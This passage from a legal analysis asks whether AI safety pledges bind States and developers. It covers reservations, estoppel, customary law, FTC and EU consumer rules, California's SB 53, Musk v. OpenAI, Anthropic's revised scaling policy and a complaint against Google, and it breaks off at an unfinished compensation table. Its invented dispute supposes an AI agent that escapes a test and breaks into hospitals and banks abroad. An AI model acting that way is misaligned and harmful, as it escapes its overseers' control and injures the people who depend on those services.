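One view is that the text itself can become binding. The scholar Caroline Chaux, whom Forteau cites, suggests that some national guidelines do not treat an express clause as decisive because later practice may change the nature of an agreement. In the ILC, Nilüfer Oral of Türkiye and Patrícia Galvão Teles of Portugal raised the problem of "evolving intent". States can come to agree about the status of an old text. In its 2014 judgment on the maritime dispute between Peru and Chile, the ICJ noted that nobody still contested that the 1952 Santiago Declaration was a treaty.

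Oyarzábal was not persuaded that later practice could turn a non-binding agreement into a treaty. He accepted that States might, through their practice, take on obligations matching their earlier political promises, but he thought those obligations might be independent of the text. He also worried that governments could use a non-binding agreement to avoid the legislative approval a treaty would need.

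Some of the authorities for the first view support less than they appear to. International courts and tribunals do consider later conduct when they classify a text, as the ICJ did in the case between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, but normally to find out what the States originally intended. That intention is much less in doubt if the participants wrote at the start that the text was not binding.

Oyarzábal's explanation also fits N and O better. If their conduct created an obligation, it should bind only the two of them, and only to report incidents within 72 hours. If their conduct had instead turned the text into a treaty, it might also bind the other six governments, perhaps even to paragraphs that nobody had ever applied. The two views would lead to much the same result only if all eight governments had treated the whole text as law.

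### A public disclaimer and a private reassurance

The hardest case is a government that contradicts its public reservation in private. State P endorses a declaration on dangerous AI models and attaches a statement that it accepts no legal obligation. The statement worries State Q, and a week later P's foreign minister privately reassures Q's ambassador. Q then closes its own monitoring programme. After two years, P stops sending warnings and cites its public statement.

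P's statement defeats a claim based on the declaration. Q has to rely on the private conversation, and the result depends on what the minister said in it.

| What P's foreign minister tells Q | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "We fully intend to honour the declaration" | P owes Q nothing in law, because a government can intend to keep a political commitment |
| "Our statement was meant for our parliament. Between us, paragraph 4 is legally binding" | P is probably bound, because it has withdrawn its reservation as far as Q is concerned |
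| "You can count on our warnings, so you can close your programme" | Doubtful, and Q will probably need estoppel |

In the second row, Q would not need to show that it relied on anything. A foreign minister has the authority to bind a State through a private promise to another State, as Ihlen did for Norway in his promise to Denmark. If Q accepted the promise, the two governments could also have made an agreement. Q's difficulty would be proving what the minister said.

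In the third row, Q can point out that P's reassurance came after its disclaimer, was more specific, and was addressed to Q alone. P also encouraged the step that caused the loss. The *Chagos* tribunal held that estoppel can protect reliance on a commitment whose original legal intent was ambiguous, and Q would argue that P created the ambiguity by telling the public one thing and Q another.

P would answer that estoppel requires a clear and consistent representation, and that its two statements were not consistent. Q knew about the disclaimer and could have asked P to withdraw it in writing before closing the programme. The ICJ's reluctance to find an estoppel against Chile would help P, as would ILC members' caution about basing estoppel on positions in non-binding agreements, though neither concerned a separate private assurance.

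None of these authorities decides the case, but on balance they favour P. That result is uncomfortable because it lets P reassure Q without taking on an obligation. A tribunal that disliked it could apply the public disclaimer only to the declaration and judge the minister's words on their own. Q would then have a good claim, since the words were clear and P could see that Q would act on them.

Q could have protected itself by sending P a short diplomatic note before closing the programme: "Q understands that P accepts a legal duty to send these warnings, despite its public statement." P would then have had to confirm or deny this. If P had said nothing while Q dismissed its staff, P's silence would have supported claims of both estoppel and acquiescence.

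### What a valid reservation leaves in place

A reservation only prevents new obligations, even when it works perfectly. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention may not help anyone make biological weapons. If they repeat this in an AI declaration and add that the declaration is not legally binding, they are still bound by the convention. They also remain bound by customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when States follow a general practice and accept it as law. Fife reports that the ILC's commentary should emphasise that participants in non-binding agreements remain bound by the rules and fundamental principles of international law.

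A non-binding text can also affect what an existing treaty means. In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted conclusions on how States' later agreements and practice bear on treaty interpretation. Under these conclusions, a court can take into account an agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning even if that agreement is not legally binding. The parties must share an understanding of the meaning, and each must know of that understanding and accept it.

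If all the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention declared that supplying an AI model trained to design pathogens can count as forbidden help, a court would have to consider the declaration even if they had called it non-binding. A declaration by only thirty of them would carry less weight, because it would not show what all the parties had agreed.

A State that wants to avoid this effect needs different words, such as "This declaration does not express any agreement on the interpretation of an existing treaty." It should also check whether the treaty gives force to joint interpretations. Under a 2018 investment treaty between Argentina and the United Arab Emirates, an interpretation agreed by the two States binds any arbitral tribunal hearing a case under the treaty. If they issued such an interpretation in a summit communiqué, a general non-binding clause might not stop a tribunal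 from applying it.

The ILC's other set of conclusions from 2018 explains how to identify customary law. A text that States adopt at a conference cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can be evidence that one exists or is developing. A non-binding clause usually weakens that evidence, because it is hard to show that governments accepted a rule as law through a text in which they said they were not making law.

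A clause saying that a declaration creates no new obligations does not always protect the participants. The same declaration might also state that existing law requires human control over nuclear weapons. The two statements are consistent, and a court could cite the one about existing law as evidence of what the participants believe the law already is. A participant that disagrees with that statement should object to it specifically.

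A general disclaimer also won't exempt a State from a customary rule that develops later. Under the ILC's conclusions, a State can exempt itself only by objecting while the rule is still forming. It must state the objection clearly, make it known to other States and maintain it. If States came to accept a legal duty to report serious AI incidents, a government that had said at one summit "this declaration is not binding" would not have objected to that duty, because its statement was only about the declaration. Even a persistent objection would not exempt a State from a peremptory rule such as the ban on genocide.

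## What can hold a company to its pledge

A developer that joins an AI declaration has little reason to reserve its position under international law, because the rules on agreements, unilateral declarations, estoppel and acquiescence concern States. The greater concern is that customers, donors, investors and regulators may have claims against it under national law.

### Why the promise is not an international obligation

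In 1933 Persia granted an oil concession to a British company, later called Anglo-Iranian Oil, after the League of Nations helped settle a dispute between the British and Persian governments over an earlier concession. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The United Kingdom needed a treaty to give the Court jurisdiction, so it argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with the British government.

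In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952), the International Court of Justice held that Iran's oil concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. The United Kingdom was not a party to it, and the League of Nations' help in the negotiations did not change that. A government that hosts AI developers, negotiates a text with them and publishes the result has done roughly what the League did.

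Companies can still end up in disputes governed by international law. In 1977 an arbitrator applied international law to Libya's oil concessions with two American companies, partly because the contracts referred to its principles. But the companies' contracts with Libya were detailed and provided for arbitration. None of the main AI pledges is known to have a comparable clause.

The ILC's 2026 definition excludes private bodies, but it allows for a text to bind under national law. Fife noted that a text could bind only one of its participants in this way. By the same logic, a sentence in the Paris Call might bind only one developer, under the law of its home country.

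### When a State answers for a developer

Under the ILC's 2001 articles on State responsibility, a State is responsible for a company's conduct only in limited circumstances. It is responsible if national law gave the company governmental authority and the company was using that authority. If a statute let a private laboratory decide which AI models may go on sale, for example, those decisions would count as the State's. The State is also responsible if the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. A State can take on responsibility afterwards by acknowledging the conduct and adopting it as its own.

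Regulating a developer, buying its models or owning its shares does not alone make a state responsible for the developer's conduct. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ required "effective control" over the particular operations, and found that the United States lacked such control over the rebels it had financed and equipped. A defence ministry that only licenses a model is much further from that standard than one that orders the developer to remove a safeguard for a specific operation.

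Even then, the State must have broken an obligation of its own. If a developer skips a test it promised in Seoul, and someone shows that the government told it to, the government has not broken a promise, because only the developer made one. The other State would need to identify a treaty or customary rule that skipping the test violated.

A duty of due diligence may be more useful, since it concerns what the State itself did about private conduct. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a State must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other States' rights. Due diligence requires reasonable efforts to prevent the harm, so a State can meet the duty even if the harm occurs.

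Pledges can help show what efforts were reasonable. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ accepted that non-binding norms can inform the standard of diligence. If ten developers have publicly committed to keep a way to halt their models, their home governments will find it hard to argue that nobody thought this necessary or possible. A government that endorsed the same text will also struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

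However, a pledge can't create the underlying duty. Governments disagree about whether a general duty of due diligence applies to harmful activity in cyberspace, and in 2015 a UN group of experts listed the idea among voluntary norms. A State that suffered an attack by a foreign developer's AI system would have to show that the duty exists before the broken pledge could serve as evidence.

### Contract and reliance

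In most legal systems a public promise can become a contract. The classic English example is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided in 1892. The company advertised £100 to anyone who used its inhaler as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill used it as directed and caught influenza, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay. The advertisement was addressed to the whole world, but it asked readers to do something specific, which Carlill had done.

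American and English law normally enforce a promise as a contract only if each side gives or promises something in exchange, which is called consideration. A developer that promises the public it will test its models asks for nothing in return. The 2023 White House commitments and the 2026 accord have the same problem, because the government took on no duties in either. The promise must also be definite enough for a court to enforce, which would exclude much of the Paris Call.

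A customer has a contract with the developer, but standard terms of service often include a clause making them the whole agreement, so it is hard to add a promise from a summit declaration. A large customer could have the pledge copied into its own contract. A government that buys AI systems could do the same and then sue as a purchaser.

In the United States, promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without consideration. It usually requires a promise, a reasonable expectation that the promise will lead someone to act, action that follows from it, and injustice that only enforcement can avoid. Suppose a developer promises a hospital network six months' notice before it withdraws a safety filter, and the network dismisses its own reviewers because of that promise. The network would have a good claim if the developer then withdrew the filter without notice, but someone who merely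 read the Seoul commitments and felt reassured would have none. The doctrine is narrower in England, where it generally serves as a defence and does not create a claim.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The most extensive litigation over a developer's early promises is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in August 2024, arguing that OpenAI had promised to remain an open-source nonprofit and then built a for-profit business. The promises were mostly about OpenAI's structure, although the founders had also agreed by email that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

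Musk first asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). There was no signed contract or gift document, and Musk relied mainly on emails, including a 2015 exchange in which Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk replied, "Agree on all." The court considered the emails suggestive but insufficient, and called his likelihood of success a "toss-up".

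Two months later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) that the emails did not form an express contract. But Musk had alleged enough to continue arguing that the parties' conduct had created an implied one. He later chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead, a claim to recover a benefit that the other side unfairly kept, so the court never decided whether there was an implied contract.

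Musk's Californian false advertising claim is the closest to a case about a public pledge, and it failed. OpenAI announced on its website in December 2015 that it would aim to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk could not have relied on that statement when he agreed to fund the project, because by his own account he had agreed that June, and he had helped write the announcement. Other claimants would not have helped write the pledge, but they would still have to show that they saw it, acted on it and lost money or property.

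Under Californian law, making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a promise made without that intention can be fraud. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court considered the fraud claim by comparing reassurances that Altman and Brockman gave Musk in late 2017 about the nonprofit structure with Brockman's private notes from November of that year. Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they became a different kind of company three months later, "then it was a lie". The court thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive.

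A developer that sincerely promises to pause and abandons the promise two years later has not committed this kind of fraud. To prove fraud, a claimant would usually need internal documents showing that the developer never meant to pause, and is unlikely to see them before the lawsuit is well under way.

Musk also argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use the money for the purposes he had attached to it. OpenAI replied that donors are not among the people who can enforce such a trust. The court disagreed, relying partly on an earlier case in which a donor who had paid for a university chair in heart surgery was allowed to sue over how the university filled it. The court left for trial whether Musk had attached the two conditions he claimed. A member of the public who had given nothing would have no similar claim, though California's attorney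 general can enforce charitable trusts on the public's behalf.

Musk's lawsuit did not produce a ruling on whether OpenAI broke its promises. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict covered the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims. *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary on Mondaq, explains that the jury was advisory and that the judge adopted its findings two days later. Under the instructions on the verdict form, jurors were to skip the merits of any claim they found to be out of time.

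The jury did not find that Musk's account of the alleged promises was false. Savitt, a defence lawyer, nevertheless told reporters that it had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk's lawyers asked for a separate final judgment so they could appeal at once. By mid-August the court had not granted one, and it had sent the whole case, including competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, to mediation.

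The time limit could also bar other claims. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, so he could not have discovered the full extent of the change until 2023. Safety pledges may well weaken gradually too, through a series of revised frameworks. If someone waits for the final revision before suing, a court may find that an earlier one should have alerted them.

OpenAI's promises to public officials are probably more binding than those it made to Musk. The attorneys general of Delaware and California already had legal authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, and in October 2025 they let the company restructure in return for its promises. One was to keep a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release.

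### Promises that mislead customers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statement, so it avoids several of the problems that defeated Musk.

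The FTC has enforced voluntary promises, especially about privacy. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over claims that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google had also told people that it followed a voluntary advertising industry code of conduct, and the FTC alleged that this was false.

The FTC can most easily challenge an AI pledge as deceptive when the pledge describes what a company does now. If a developer's website says "we test every model for biological risks before release" and it has released two without testing them, the statement is false. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the FTC would need to show that the company did not intend to keep it, had no reasonable basis for making it, or kept presenting it as current after abandoning it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. That seems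 easy for a claim that a chatbot is safe for children and much harder for a commitment about training runs that customers never see.

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so users cannot sue under it, though many US states have similar laws that allow private claims. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. The Cato Institute asked of the September accord whether the FTC could impose sanctions on its own while a case was pending. Under section 5 it could not, because it has to prove its case or reach a settlement. Cato also asked whether a favourable audit would protect a company. An audit would be useful evidence that the company's statements were true, but section 5 does not make it a defence.

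Reuters reported in September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of several AI developers ("FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI"). The investigation does not establish that any of them broke the law, and no court is known to have applied section 5 of the FTC Act to a broken AI safety pledge.

Under Article 6(2)(b) of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code of conduct it has agreed to be bound by, provided three conditions are met. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. The company must have indicated in its commercial practice, for instance in advertising, that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as buying a subscription, that they would not otherwise have taken.

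The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, that sets out how the companies adopting it will behave. The Seoul commitments arguably meet that definition. Their promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit was firm, and anyone could check whether a company had kept it. Under the Paris Call, a regulator could verify whether a developer had disclosed its models' known risks, but the heavily qualified commitment on independent evaluation would be hard to enforce.

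Developers could avoid Article 6(2)(b) simply by not mentioning these texts to consumers. A minister's press release listing the participants is not the company's commercial practice. If a company puts "signatory of the Paris Call" on its subscription page, the position changes. (If it does so without having signed, the directive treats the claim as unfair in all circumstances, provided the Call counts as a code of conduct.)

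Since 27 September 2026, EU law has required companies that make claims to consumers about their future environmental performance to have clear and verifiable commitments, a realistic plan and regular checks by an independent expert. It has no equivalent for AI safety promises, so regulators still have to rely on the general rules. The same requirements would suit promises about evaluations and shutdown mechanisms.

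### Investors and people who are harmed

Investors in the United States can sue a company if they lost money by relying on a false statement that it made knowingly or recklessly and that mattered to the value of its securities. They can also sue private companies that sell shares. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

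General promises of good behaviour rarely satisfy this test. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded shareholders by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it, because the court considered such a code inherently aspirational. A developer's statement that it "takes safety seriously" would probably fail too. A statement in a share prospectus that an outside laboratory had tested every model could satisfy the test, because it is either true or false.

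A pledge may also affect a negligence case after an AI system has injured someone. The injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments can help set that standard, because courts look at what similar companies do and what experts recommend. If most developers test for a known danger, one that doesn't will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

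By this route, a pledge might even affect a company that never made it. Cato suggests that courts could come to treat the September accord as an industry standard, which would then apply to a new developer that had refused to sign. That seems possible, but only if the accord describes what competent developers actually do. Global News reported that the Paris participants also promised to work on a public repository of risk assessments in a common format, which would make it easier to compare developers' practices.

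Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless. Similarly, a developer might be negligent even if it met every commitment in the accord, and it might not be liable for negligence if the commitment it broke went beyond reasonable care. Negligence law also does little about a broken pledge that has not yet hurt anyone.

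### Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the problem of voluntary promises most directly. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law applies this term to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

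The company still decides much of what it promises. SB 53 lists the subjects that the framework must cover, such as risk thresholds, outside evaluation and the internal use of models, but the company sets its own thresholds. The law punishes a company for ignoring its framework, but the company can weaken the framework as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

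Only California's attorney general can bring a case for those penalties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute was about what the framework's wording meant, which suggests that developers now have a reason to write their frameworks carefully, and perhaps to promise less in them.

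After amendments, New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (Mondaq, April 2026). Developers have to register from November 2026, according to "NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce" (WXXI News, October 2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

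The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which include evaluating their most powerful models and reducing systemic risks. Developers that don't sign must show compliance some other way. A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically breach the Act, but it loses its easiest defence.

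The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendments to the Act delayed its separate rules on high-risk systems. If a developer under investigation offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Act also lets the Commission make that offer binding by a formal decision. The voluntary commitment then becomes a legal duty, and nobody has to prove a contract, a false statement or reliance to enforce it.

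### What the cautious words do

The effect of "voluntary", and of the Seoul text's "may evolve", depends heavily on the legal route.

| Route | "Voluntary" | "May evolve" |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Suggests that nobody exchanged promises, but does not undo a contract that exists | Can make the promise too uncertain to enforce if the company may change it at will |
| Promissory estoppel | Makes reliance somewhat harder to justify | Warns people not to rely on the promise lasting |
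| FTC Act, section 5 | Has little effect, because a voluntary statement can still mislead | Helps with an announced change, but not with a secret departure |
| EU rule on codes of conduct | Has almost no effect, because the rule is about codes that no law imposes | Can make a commitment less firm, though a promise to explain changes may itself be firm |
| Securities law | Helps the company argue that the statement was aspirational | Serves as a warning, unless the change has already happened |
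| Negligence | Does not excuse carelessness | Gives little protection, because the standard of care also changes |
| SB 53 | Has no effect on a framework that the law requires | Matches the company's right to amend, but it must publish the change and its reasons |
| EU code and AI Act | Describes the choice to sign the code, not the duties in the Act | Lets the company update its methods while those duties continue |

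### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

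A contract claim would fail unless somebody had bargained for the pause. An employee who had turned down a better-paid job because of that promise might try promissory estoppel. But earlier versions of the policy let the board amend it, so Anthropic would reply that nobody could reasonably have counted on the promise lasting.

The FTC would also have a weak case on these facts, because Anthropic announced the change. The FTC has objected when companies rewrote their privacy policies and applied the new terms to data they had already collected. Removing a promise about future models is not retroactive in that way. The case would be much stronger if Anthropic had kept advertising the old pledge after February, or if internal documents showed that it never meant to pause.

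California's SB 53 was already in force, but it may not have covered the pause pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. If the pledge appeared only in the voluntary document, the duty to follow the published framework did not apply to it. Even if the pledge was in both, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons on time. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would apply either way.

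The new policy is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promises. The clause on evolving approaches allows a change of method, and Anthropic gave public reasons. But Anthropic also promised to hold back a model if no safeguard can make it safe enough, with no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. Anthropic could answer that it sets its own thresholds and has not yet crossed one without safeguards. The other participants could reasonably ask whether it still stands by that promise, though none of them could take the question to court.

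So Anthropic probably broke no law by dropping the pledge. The change may well have been bad for safety, but developers that expect to be punished for withdrawing a promise would be slower to make one.

### The complaint against Google

Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025, but published a model card, a short document on the model's capabilities and safety testing, only 22 days later. A fuller version followed at the end of April. In August, *Time* magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

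The Seoul text supports the complaint only in part. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments, but the text sets no deadline for publication and lets them withhold some sensitive information. The parliamentarians had a fair argument that transparency about a model is of little use if it comes weeks after the public has started using it, though Google could say that it had kept to the wording of its promise.

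The letter had no legal force, and the people who wrote it would have struggled to bring a claim. They had no contract with Google and had not suffered a loss by relying on the pledge. British consumer law began as a copy of the EU directive, and the competition authority can now fine companies directly for misleading practices. But it would have to link the missing document to a decision consumers made, and few people choose a chatbot based on its model card. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the complaint.

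Earlier in 2025, Google had withdrawn another pledge, made in 2018, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It cited competition and geopolitics. Wildeford observed that companies can abandon such commitments with few immediate consequences. When a company withdraws a pledge openly, people at least know that it no longer applies. The Gemini complaint was about whether Google was doing what it still claimed to do, and deception law can address that kind of question if customers are affected.

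A similar delay today would be much easier to judge under California law. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Google might argue that an "experimental" release is not deployment, since the law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation. That argument would be hard to make if ordinary customers could already use the model.

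## A broken pledge followed through a dispute between States

The following dispute and its figures are invented. In May 2027 the foreign ministers of five States sign a joint statement on AI safety that includes the sentence "Each participant shall report a serious AI incident to the others within 72 hours of learning of it." The statement defines such an incident as one in which an AI system outside its operator's control damages or threatens essential services in another country. It does not mention its own legal status.

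Before the signing, State R circulates a note stating that the text "does not affect R's legal position". The other four sign anyway. In September the prime minister of State S tells the UN General Assembly: "My country will warn any country that a serious AI incident threatens, within 72 hours. You can hold us to that."

At noon on 2 March 2028, a developer with data centres in R and S tells both governments that one of its AI agents has escaped from a test and is breaking into computer systems abroad. Neither government passes this on. From 4 March the agent disrupts hospitals and banks in State V, another participant. V has lost $90 million by 20 March, when it finally learns the cause from a journalist. W and X, the other two participants, are unharmed.

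### Obligation and breach

V first needs an obligation that R or S owed it.

| Route | Against R | Against S |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Fails, because R's note shows that it accepted no new duty | Probably succeeds, because S signed a text with a definite act and deadline |
| Unilateral declaration | Fails, because R made no promise of its own | Probably succeeds, because the prime minister publicly repeated a duty that S had already accepted |
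| Estoppel | Fails, because V knew of R's note | Fails, because V gave nothing up in reliance on S |
| Acquiescence | Fails, because nobody made a legal claim that R had to answer | Fails for the same reason |

V has another argument against R that does not depend on the pledge. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters in 1946, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. V can argue that R also knew of a danger coming from its territory and gave no warning. R's note leaves its existing duties in place, but V may still lose because governments disagree about whether the duty to warn extends to cyberspace.

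S's 72 hours ran out at noon on 5 March. V has to show only that S knew about the escaped agent and stayed silent, not that S was responsible for it. Most of the evidence is in S's files. The ICJ faced this problem in *Corfu Channel* and let the United Kingdom rely more freely on inference, because Albania controlled the place where the evidence was. A copy of the developer's message would be much better than inference.

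### Who may complain

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a State is injured by a breach if the duty was owed to it individually. It is also injured if the duty was owed to a group of States, or to all States, and the breach specially affected that State. V is an injured State in either case.

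W and X can also complain about S. The statement requires each participant to report "to the others", so S owed a report to each of them. They could ask for a finding of breach and a promise not to repeat it, but not for compensation, because they lost no money.

The prime minister's speech covers more States than the joint statement does, because she promised to warn "any country" under threat. If the agent also attacked banks in State Y, Y could rely on that promise even though it never signed the statement. State Z could not rely on it because Z was never in danger.

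Z's position would be harder to judge if she had promised to publish every incident report to the world. Z might then argue that S had promised publication to each State separately, and so owed it to Z. Or it might argue that S owed the duty to the international community as a whole, in which case the ILC's articles allow even an uninjured State to complain. A promise addressed to everyone is not enough for the second argument, because duties of that kind protect interests that all States share. The accepted examples are rules such as the ban on genocide.

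The ICJ has let States that were not themselves injured sue under treaties that protect a common interest. It allowed Belgium to sue Senegal under the Convention against Torture in 2012, and The Gambia to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2022. It is not known to have done the same for a unilateral promise. The *Nuclear Tests* judgment doesn't settle whether it would, because France had addressed its promise to the whole world, but the only two States that sued were from the region where France was testing.

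An uninjured State that is allowed to sue can ask the Court to order S to stop the breach, give assurances that it will not happen again, and compensate V, but the suing State cannot claim money for itself.

### Finding a court

Even with a right to complain, V can bring the case to the ICJ only if both States consent. The court held in 1995, when Portugal sued Australia over East Timor, that this applies even to duties owed to the whole world.

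*Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) sets out four ways a State can consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Two States can agree to submit a particular dispute. A State can accept a case after another has filed it, as France did in 2006 when Djibouti sued it. A treaty can provide for the Court to hear certain disputes, and such treaties are the most important source of compulsory jurisdiction in practice. A State can also deposit a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance towards any other State that has done the same. Lawyers call this method "compulsory jurisdiction", although no State has to make a declaration. The Court's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) explains that a State that makes one undertakes to appear if another State that has made one sues it.

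Iceland's declaration of 26 February 2026 brought the number of States that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to 75, according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026). The United States, China and France are not among them.

| State | Declaration in force | How it came to this |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Ended its 1946 declaration in October 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it |
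| China | No | Told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the declaration the previous Chinese government had made in 1946 |
| France | No | Ended its 1966 declaration in January 1974, during the nuclear tests cases |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with wide exceptions | Replaced its earlier declaration in February 2017 |

The dates come from the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. The entry for the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* in the Dutch government's treaty database, which includes changes up to March 2026, still shows no declaration by the first three. So if the United States and China disputed what their presidents said in Lima about AI and nuclear weapons, neither could use this system to sue the other.

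The International Court of Justice's page *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017) sets out Britain's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The declaration excludes disputes with any present or former member of the Commonwealth, so Canada and India could not use it to sue over an AI pledge. It also excludes suits by States that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier. Finally, it excludes disputes connected with nuclear weapons, unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have consented and joined the case. A British promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would therefore be almost impossible to litigate.

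Another State must also give the United Kingdom six months' written notice before suing, while the United Kingdom can amend its declaration with immediate effect. It could receive a notice about a broken AI pledge and exclude AI disputes the next day. Penny concludes that the British declaration probably has no meaningful compulsory effect. Langrish, speaking for the British government in *United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court of Justice*, cited the declaration to the UN General Assembly as proof of British support for the Court. Penny is right about the legal effect, though the United Kingdom would suffer politically if it used this escape in public.

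Poland adopted the same notice requirement in 2024, but changes to its declaration take effect only after six months. A State can therefore normally sue Poland at the end of the notice period, before any change that would exclude the case takes effect.

Of the six States in the Paris Call, Bahrain and France have no declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway do, but in 2023 Canada copied the British notice clause almost word for word. According to Marquardt's *Necessitated Negotiations* (2026), Germany narrowed its acceptance in October 2025 in response to a case Nicaragua had brought over Gaza.

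In the invented dispute, suppose that R has no declaration, like France, and that S has one in the British form. V's own declaration has no conditions. (If V had excluded disputes about national security, S could have used that exclusion against it, because exclusions work both ways.)

V cannot take R to court unless R agrees, and R has little reason to. V could try to persuade the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as Mauritius did over Chagos, but the opinion would not bind R.

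Before it can sue S, V has to send its notice and wait six months. If S amends its declaration in that time, the case will probably never begin. Once V has filed, an amendment won't stop the case. Kenya withdrew its declaration in September 2021, while Somalia's case against it was awaiting judgment, and the Court still gave judgment the following month.

S might also object that the Court cannot judge the dispute unless R takes part. The Court refuses a case if it would first have to decide whether an absent State broke the law. But here it only has to decide whether S sent its own report, so the objection should fail.

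### What the Court could order

Suppose that S does not withdraw or change its declaration and the case goes ahead. V should ask the Court to declare that S broke its obligation, and that finding is also a form of redress. V can ask for the report, since S may still hold technical records that would help V check its hospitals for anything the agent left behind. It can also ask for assurances that S will report in future, though the Court rarely orders these because it presumes that States will act in good faith.

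Compensation is harder, because V can recover only what the silence cost it.

| Part of V's loss | Amount | Did S's silence cause it? |
|---|---|---|
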